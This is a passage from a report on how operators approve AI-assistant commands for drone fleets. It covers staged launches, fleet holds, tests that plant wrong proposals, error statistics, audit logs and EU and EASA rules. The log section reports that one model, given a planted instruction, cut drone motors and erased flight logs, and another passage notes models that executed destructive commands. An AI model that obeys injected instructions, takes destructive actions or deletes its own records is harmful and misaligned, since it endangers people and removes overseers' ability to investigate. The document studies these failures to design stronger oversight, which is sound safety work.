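At least two of the five drones would almost always be at similar heights. The drones in that swarm also had to find a path clear of the others before moving off. For a small group, software can assign each drone its own height.

The check should also cover emergency routes. If a network fault cuts the link to several drones at once, they may all climb to the same return height and head for the same area. The system should not ask the operator to approve a plan that is safe only while everything works.

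### Subgroups and staged starts

Approving a command by subgroup limits how far one mistake can spread. An operator with 20 drones might approve five for the north field, check the result, and then approve the next five. Drones should be grouped by the assumptions that could be wrong, such as which map they use or what type they are. If four subgroups launched together using the same faulty map, all 20 flights would still be wrong.

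A staged start goes further by sending one drone first and holding the others on the ground until someone has checked it. If a shared error is present and the person watching notices it with probability d, the average number of drones that fly wrongly is:

```
1 + (1 − d) × 19
```

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers using the best screen refused 76% of forbidden proposals. If d is 0.76, the average falls from 20 drones to 5.6. If d is 0.136, the rate for Anthropic's testers, the average falls only to 17.4. Both rates come from people judging proposals on a screen, and judging a real drone by watching it may be easier or harder. Software can raise d by comparing the first drone's measured track with the approved one. The operator then only has to judge whether the camera shows the right place.

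Testing the first drone reveals little about faults in the others, such as a cracked propeller on the twelfth, so each drone still needs its own equipment check. Flying one drone alone also can't reveal conflicts between drones. At Lake Eola, a single test flight might have exposed the wrong centre or heading, but the collisions could only happen with at least two drones in the air. Flying one drone, then two neighbouring drones together, then the rest would test for both kinds of problem.

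Some evidence suggests that gradual growth is also easier on the operator. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms in which one drone vanished, and asked them to name its colour. When the swarm grew by two drones between clips, accuracy hardly changed, and people generally rated the task no harder than when the size stayed the same, or slightly easier. When it grew by eight, accuracy fell. The effects were modest, and spotting a missing drone is much simpler than supervising a mission, so this is a minor argument for staging compared with the chance to catch a shared error.

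### Approving drones one by one

An operator can't approve every drone in a large group separately, because it would take too long. At 33 seconds each, the median for Hossain and colleagues' ledger, approving 20 drones would take 11 minutes and approving 100 would take 55. The drones that Brown and Adams studied fly for 10 to 20 minutes. If each took off as soon as it was approved, the first would have to land by the time the operator had approved about 36 others.

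Separate approvals also protect less than they appear to, because the same person reads the same mistake in every prompt, with less care each time. If each of 20 prompts gave an independent 13.6% chance of noticing a shared error, the operator would notice it 95% of the time, but the real figure is probably much closer to 13.6%. Even if the operator noticed it on the fifteenth prompt, 14 drones would already be flying.

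The largest tests of one person directing many robots come from OFFSET, a program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that sent swarms into mock towns on military land. One team brought 139 drones and 44 ground robots to the final exercise and had more than 100 of them operating at once under a single "swarm commander" with a virtual-reality display. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

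In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says that the commander's workload peaks typically lasted three to five minutes and came in stressful conditions such as strong wind. The commander could choose a "play", a ready-made group task, and adjust it before sending it. Workload rose while the commander adjusted the play and dropped once it was under way. Starting a prepared mission plan caused no visible change in workload, because the commander only had to press a button.

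These results support approving a plan for the group instead of commands for each vehicle. They don't show that the commander would have caught a bad plan, because the researchers measured workload and mission success. The button press may even have been easy because the commander reviewed little at that point. That was reasonable in OFFSET, because the team could build its plan beforehand and refine it in a simulator. A new plan that an AI assistant writes two minutes before launch hasn't had that preparation, so if it covers a large group, it should at least run in simulation before the operator sees it.

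"One person" also leaves out much of the crew, such as the team members who changed batteries by hand in the launch zone. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), from another OFFSET team, lists five human roles, including an operator who sent the commands and an engineer responsible for the swarm's health. Commercial fleets may share the work differently. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* (Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, 2023) describes an arrangement in which several operators manage a pool of drones together. The approval record then needs to name who approved the group command and who is watching each drone, since these may be different people.

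A common rule is that commands to several vehicles always need explicit approval. This is workable if one approval can cover a whole plan, but the rule is still too broad, because it would require a prompt even for checking the battery levels of four drones.

### One pilot and several aircraft in law

In the United States, section 107.35 of the aviation regulations bars a person from acting as remote pilot for more than one drone at a time without an FAA waiver. The Lake Eola show flew under Part 107 with such an authorization. Flights beyond the pilot's sight need separate permission, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). A US solar farm with one pilot and four drones beyond the pilot's sight would therefore need both permissions.

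Delivery companies use another legal route. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2026) describes how Wing, an Alphabet subsidiary, carries packages beyond the pilot's sight under an exemption and an air carrier certificate. The proposed Part 108 is unfinished, so it does not yet offer a third route.

European law sets no general ratio of pilots to aircraft for the "specific" category. The duty to designate a remote pilot for each flight doesn't in itself prevent a company from naming the same person for several flights. However, the national authority can restrict how many drones one pilot handles as a condition of the authorization. A company can't change that restriction just by improving its approval screen, although evidence that the screen works could support its application.

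### Stopping the whole fleet

A fleet-wide hold, which tells every drone to hover, should run without approval. It is a recovery command, and the operator needs to stop all the drones at once when they share an error. A single control should trigger it, because stopping 20 drones separately would be as impractical as approving 20 commands separately.

But hovering is only a temporary refuge. Brown and Adams note that it uses more power than flying between places, and that drones returning on low batteries crowd the airspace over the launch zone. If the drones have to land one after another in a shared area, the longest safe hold is roughly:

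```
hover time left above the reserve − number of drones × time per landing
```

Suppose 20 drones each have 15 minutes of charge left and one can land every 30 seconds. Landing them all takes 10 minutes, so the hold must end within five. The screen should count down those five minutes, and if nobody acts, the software should bring the drones home in order, starting with the one with the least charge.

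Stopping can also cause a collision. A drone that misses the command keeps flying through a group that has stopped, and two drones on crossing paths may stop too close together. The Lake Eola pilot had reason to hesitate before pausing hundreds of drones mid-show. Designers should test the hold at many points in the plan before launch and mark any stretch where the drones should move apart before stopping. Resuming the mission needs explicit approval, as it does for a single drone.

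### All four drones at the solar farm

At 15:10 the operator types "Check the whole fence". The assistant assigns one side to each drone, and the panel shows this:

| Part of the panel | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Your request | "Check the whole fence", typed at 15:10 |
| Same for all four | 40 m above the docks, a photo every 50 m, return to own dock |
| Who goes where | Drone 1 west, drone 2 north, drone 3 east, drone 4 south |
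| Exceptions | Drone 3 lands with 29% charge, only 4 points above the reserve. The picture of drone 4's dock is 9 minutes old. |
| Separation | No two drones come closer than 60 m. The emergency return routes do not cross. |
| Order | Drone 2 first. The others wait for your second approval. |
| Buttons | Do not launch / Change the plan / Launch drone 2 first |

The operator takes a new picture of drone 4's dock, sees that it is clear, and launches drone 2. Ninety seconds later, the drone hovers where the map places the start of the north fence. Its measured position matches the plan, but its camera shows the public road. Someone uploaded a new site map that morning, and it is offset by 15 m. The route looked right on the panel because the software drew it on the same map, and the geofence had shifted by the same distance.

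The operator sends drone 2 home. The other three have not left their docks, so the error has wasted only one short flight. After someone corrects the map, the coordinates change, so the old approval no longer applies. The operator approves the new plan, and this time the camera shows the fence.

The second approval serves as the second deliberate step that the tier table required for launching all four drones. It is better than typing a number because the operator has a picture from the air that didn't exist at the first approval. If the operator had not answered within a minute, drone 2 would have flown home and the others would have stayed where they were.

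The remaining drones take off 20 seconds apart. On the east side, the wind is stronger than forecast, and drone 3 turns back early on a low battery without operator approval. The assistant proposes that drone 4 finish the east fence. Drone 4 would enter airspace that drone 3 is still using to return, so the software blocks the route until drone 3 has landed, then checks drone 4's battery and asks the operator to approve the change.

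## Testing whether the confirmation step catches errors

During the fence inspection, the operator noticed the public road in drone 2's picture and sent the drone home. Another operator might have glanced at the picture and launched the other three drones. The most direct way to find out how often that would happen is to show operators wrong proposals and count how many they approve.

### Planting wrong proposals

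In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, only the text of one prompt changed. Changing only the text would not be safe on a drone system, because if the panel shows a false plan while the ground control station holds a real one, a tap could launch a flight that nobody has reviewed. A planted proposal should therefore have no command behind it, and the test software should be unable to create an approval record. After the operator decides, the panel can show that the proposal was a test.

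In a simulator, the tester can let a wrong plan run and show the operator the result. Tests during ordinary shifts are more realistic, but they should run only while every drone is docked, so that they never interfere with a real emergency.

| Kind of error | Planted proposal | Where an attentive operator could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong place | A route to the south gate, after a request to check the north gate | The map |
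| Wrong vehicle | Drone 3, while a technician is working at its dock | The dock picture |
| Wrong height | 20 m above the dock, which leaves 8 m of clearance at the gate | The smallest clearance |
| Harmful sequence | Raising the height limit from 60 m to 120 m, then climbing to 100 m | The list of steps |

Each planted error should pass the fixed checks, because operators never see the proposals that those checks block. It should also be visible on the panel, because an error that operators can't see, such as a mast missing from the map, would test the map rather than the operator.

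The share of errors reviewers catch depends on which kinds the test includes. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers using the ledger screen approved 7 of 40 proposals (17.5%) whose fault was visible in the action itself, such as a forbidden recipient, and 22 of 80 (27.5%) whose fault depended on earlier steps.

The test should pair every wrong proposal with a correct one that looks equally unusual, such as a flight to the south gate that the operator did request. Otherwise, an operator who rejects every unusual proposal will appear careful. Hossain and colleagues built 36 matched pairs of this kind and held back 24 of them to test their monitor.

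The software should plant errors at random times, so that some appear early in a shift and others after hours of routine approvals. Planted errors should also be rare, because people who keep finding mistakes start looking for them. This makes testing slow, since at one planted error per operator per week, six operators need ten weeks to see 60 errors.

Operators should know that tests happen, but not when. If managers punish individuals for missing errors, operators will learn to refuse too many commands. Knowing about the tests may make people more careful, in which case the results hold only while the tests continue.

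### Two error rates

A test should report both the unsafe approval rate and the share of good proposals that operators refuse. Otherwise, a useless screen that frightened operators into refusing everything would get a perfect score.

Combining the two rates into one accuracy figure can be misleading. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the proposals were bad, and overall accuracy was 80.8% with the ledger and 68.3% with the plain prompt. The table shows the results of applying the same approval rates to 1,000 proposals, of which only ten are bad.

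| Screen | Wrong proposals approved | Good proposals refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5.5 of 10 | 82.5 of 990 | 91.2% |
| Ledger | 2.4 of 10 | 140.3 of 990 | 85.7% |

The plain prompt now looks more accurate, although it lets through more than twice as many wrong commands as the ledger. The ledger stops about three more wrong commands but causes about 58 more mistaken refusals. If each mistaken refusal costs $5, the ledger is worth using when a wrong command would cost more than about $94. Including the extra reading time at $40 an hour raises this to roughly $155. The approval rates would probably change if errors were this rare, so a designer should repeat the calculation with rates from the site's own tests.

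The designer should also decide beforehand how many extra refusals of good proposals are acceptable. Hossain and colleagues had too few decisions to establish that the ledger kept approvals of good proposals within five percentage points of the log's rate.

### How many planted errors are enough

If operators catch all 60 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be near 5%, by the rule of three. One miss in 60 raises the 95% upper limit to 7.7%, and three misses raise it to 12.4%.

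The result is less certain for each kind of error than for all four kinds together. With 15 planted errors of each kind, a perfect score means the miss rate for wrong heights could still be as high as 18%. Lowering that limit to 5% for every kind would take a perfect score on 59 errors of each, or 236 in total.

These figures also hold only if every decision is independent, and ten decisions by one operator are not. In the extreme case, where each operator catches every error or none, sixty errors shared among six operators are a sample of only six, and the share of operators in a larger workforce who catch none could be as high as 39%. Hossain and colleagues allowed for this by modelling differences between participants and between scenarios. A site should at least report how many people it tested.

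Comparing two panels takes even more data. The raw gap between the log and the ledger was 8.3 points. Hossain and colleagues had 120 planted errors per panel, but a test needs about 455 per panel to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, even if every decision is independent.

When a design fails, the tester should fix it and repeat the whole test with new examples, including the kinds of error that operators caught. After some changes, Ramos Silva and Burke re-flew only the drone trials that had failed, and they warn that this raises pass rates even without a fix. When they repeated 17 flights that had passed, only 14 passed again.

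### Signs in ordinary logs

Planted errors are too rare to show a problem quickly. Ordinary logs can reveal it sooner, but each sign has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it is worrying | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals faster than anyone can read the panel | The operator may be tapping by reflex. | The operator may have checked the route on another screen first. |
| No refusals for weeks | Errors may be getting through. | There may have been no errors to refuse. |
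| A growing list of commands that run without a prompt | People may be removing prompts because they find them tiresome. | The rules may be narrow and the trust well founded. |
| Nobody opens the detailed values | Operators may be accepting the summary unread. | The summary and map may have been enough. |

To detect approvals given too quickly for the operator to have read the command, the site needs a measured reading time. If the fastest correct decision in training took 9 seconds, a run of two-second approvals deserves attention. A slow approval doesn't show that the operator checked the command, since they may have been on the phone.

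Over short periods, a lack of refusals is weak evidence that the operator is missing errors. Suppose 1% of proposals are wrong, and an operator catches 76% of them and never refuses a good one. At eight flights a day, with one proposal per flight, there is still about a 30% chance that 20 working days will pass without a refusal.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow-list rule for some shell commands, and Anthropic reports that this share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. These figures do not show whether the rules were reasonable.

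Frequent blocks are also weak evidence that the confirmation step catches errors. Anthropic cites its customer Gusto, where the AI reviewer blocks something in about 10% of sessions, as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure does not show how many of those blocks were correct. Signs like these are best used to decide where to plant the next test errors.

### What a log entry must hold

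After a bad flight, an investigator needs to know what the operator asked for, what the panel showed and what the drone did. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They describe a tool call by the people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and arguments, the permission, the time, and where the information came from. A confirmation log needs all of this, plus a copy of the screen.

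| Part of the entry | Example for the north gate |
|---|---|
| Request | "Check the north gate", with the time and the operator's account |
| Software | Versions of the model, its instructions, the panel, the map and the tier rules |
| Proposal | All seven commands with their exact values, and the source of each value |
| Screen | The panel as the operator saw it, including the age of the dock picture and any details the operator opened |
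| Decision | Approved, refused, changed or expired, with the times when the panel appeared and the operator acted |
| Permission | The approval record, or the rule that let the command run without one |
| Final checks | Wind, battery and position just before sending |
| Result | Telemetry and checked photos, with the assistant's report stored separately |

A log entry containing only "approved, 14:04" would not show whether the dock picture was nine seconds or nine minutes old. Refused and automatically confirmed commands need entries too.

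The assistant must not be able to alter this log. In the trials with a planted instruction, xAI's Grok 4.20, with reasoning switched off, cut the motors in all ten trials and erased the flight logs in six. A second copy should therefore be kept on a system that the assistant's tools cannot reach.

### Moving a command between tiers

Test results and logs together can support a change of tier. Relaxing a confirmation rule should take more evidence than tightening it. Before a command moves to a less strict tier, the site should have:

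| Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|
| A limit on the worst plausible loss, with no injury in it | The threshold calculation does not cover injuries. |
| An error-free record as long as the threshold requires | A shorter record could hide too high an error rate. |
| A replacement check that has caught its own planted errors | No person will be looking at each command. |
| A named person who signs and dates the change | Someone has to answer for the decision and review it later. |

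The command should return to its stricter tier at once after an error that exceeds the expected loss, a failed test, or a change to the map, the sensors, the permitted arguments, the model or the model's settings. On the PX4 autopilot, the eleven models that Ramos Silva and Burke tested passed between 60% and 100% of their routine missions, and two carried out a destructive command when tested with the planted instruction. A clean record with one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor. If a provider can update a model without changing its name, the site should use a fixed version or rerun its tests regularly.

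This rule should never add a confirmation prompt to a recovery command. If a new model starts proposing bad landings, the site should restrict where the drone can land or stop the model from ordering landings.

"Turn the camera" is a simple case. Turning it towards the gate is already in the low tier, but any other direction could photograph a neighbour's garden, so suppose the site starts by asking for approval each time. The designer then adds a check that calculates the area in view and blocks any direction where that area crosses the boundary. The tester plants 60 such directions, and the check blocks them all. With a loss of $1, the threshold calculation doesn't require an error-free record, so a named manager can let the camera turn automatically to any view inside the boundary.

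| Later event | What happens to "turn the camera" |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model arrives | It needs approval until the model has handled a set of ordinary camera requests correctly in a simulator. |
| Someone uploads a new site map | It needs approval until the boundary check passes its 60 directions again. |
| One photo shows the neighbour's garden | It needs approval until someone finds the cause. |
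| Staff start using the camera to check the landing area for people | It needs approval while that check is under way, because a wrong view could now lead to an injury. |

In the last case, neither the command nor the software has changed, so nothing would automatically trigger a review. Someone has to review the tiers whenever staff find a new use for the drone.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

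In European law, the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* also requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. For an airborne drone, a safe state would be a hover or a landing rather than cutting the motors.

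Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. It does not require approval of every action or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A planted-error test still provides useful evidence of whether oversight is effective, because a person can know about automation bias and still approve the wrong gate.

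Euronews (2025) reported in November 2025 that the Commission had proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay became law in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
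| High-risk AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in products listed in Section B of Annex I | Not directly |

Systems already on the market before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

Drones are in the last row. Annex I, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes unmanned aircraft and "equipment to control them remotely". For these products, the Commission must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Under the 2026 law, software that only offers assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that can launch a drone probably meets that condition, while one that only captions photos does not.

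A drone system could still come under Annex III because of how it is used. If the solar farm's software identified intruders remotely by their faces, Article 14 would require two competent people to confirm each identification before anyone acted on it. The exceptions to this requirement concern law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

### What EASA's guidance asks for

For most drone assistants, the aviation rules will therefore matter more than Article 14. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA divides AI into three levels. At Level 1, the software assists and a person carries out every action. At Level 2, the software can choose and carry out actions, but a person can override them at any time and remains accountable. At Level 3, the software has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or is not involved. The solar-farm assistant is most likely at Level 2, because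 one approval lets it carry out seven commands. The paper also calls for recording data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation, which is another reason to keep the log described above.

This guidance is not binding, and much of it is unfinished. A draft third issue extends it to Level 3, and EASA (2026) invited comments on the draft until 12 August. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, the draft describes an independent oversight system that can constrain or override the AI and that alerts the operator. Their own server constrains the model but sends no alert. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these are a first step, and EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

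In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. EASA also suggests that approved organizations may not need to qualify an AI tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If operators miss a quarter of planted errors, an approval button would be a poor basis for that exemption.

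### Who takes the blame

An operator who approves a wrong flight leaves a record of the decision, even if almost anyone would have made the same mistake. Critics of human oversight argue that a person in this position serves mainly to take the blame. They sometimes call this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

There is evidence for this objection. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, yet under EASA's Level 2 the person remains accountable. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If so, telling operators about automation bias may do little to prevent it and may make their later mistakes look more like their own fault.

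One reply is that people can catch errors that software cannot. This is convincing when the operator has separate information, such as the camera picture that showed the map was wrong. It is less convincing when the operator only rereads what the software has already checked, since Anthropic's testers caught few of the commands that the AI reviewer had missed.

Another reply is that somebody has to answer for an AI system's actions. Surapani and colleagues want each action to be traceable to a person, but they also assign operational responsibility to the organization that configures the agent and sets its policies. Knowing who approved a command does not settle who was at fault. Regulators fined Citigroup after its trader clicked through the warnings. At Lake Eola, the NTSB named the pilot's error as the probable cause but also found that the company had no formal second check.

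Planted-error tests make it harder to put all the blame on the operator. A company that knows its operators miss 40% of wrong routes can't reasonably present their approval as the main protection. It should add a fixed limit, improve the panel or withdraw the command. This gives companies a reason not to test, so regulators or customers may have to demand the results.

The test results also help assign responsibility after an accident. If the panel clearly showed the south gate and operators catch that error 95% of the time in tests, it is fair to ask why this operator missed it. If they catch it only 20% of the time, the company has to explain why it relied on their approval.
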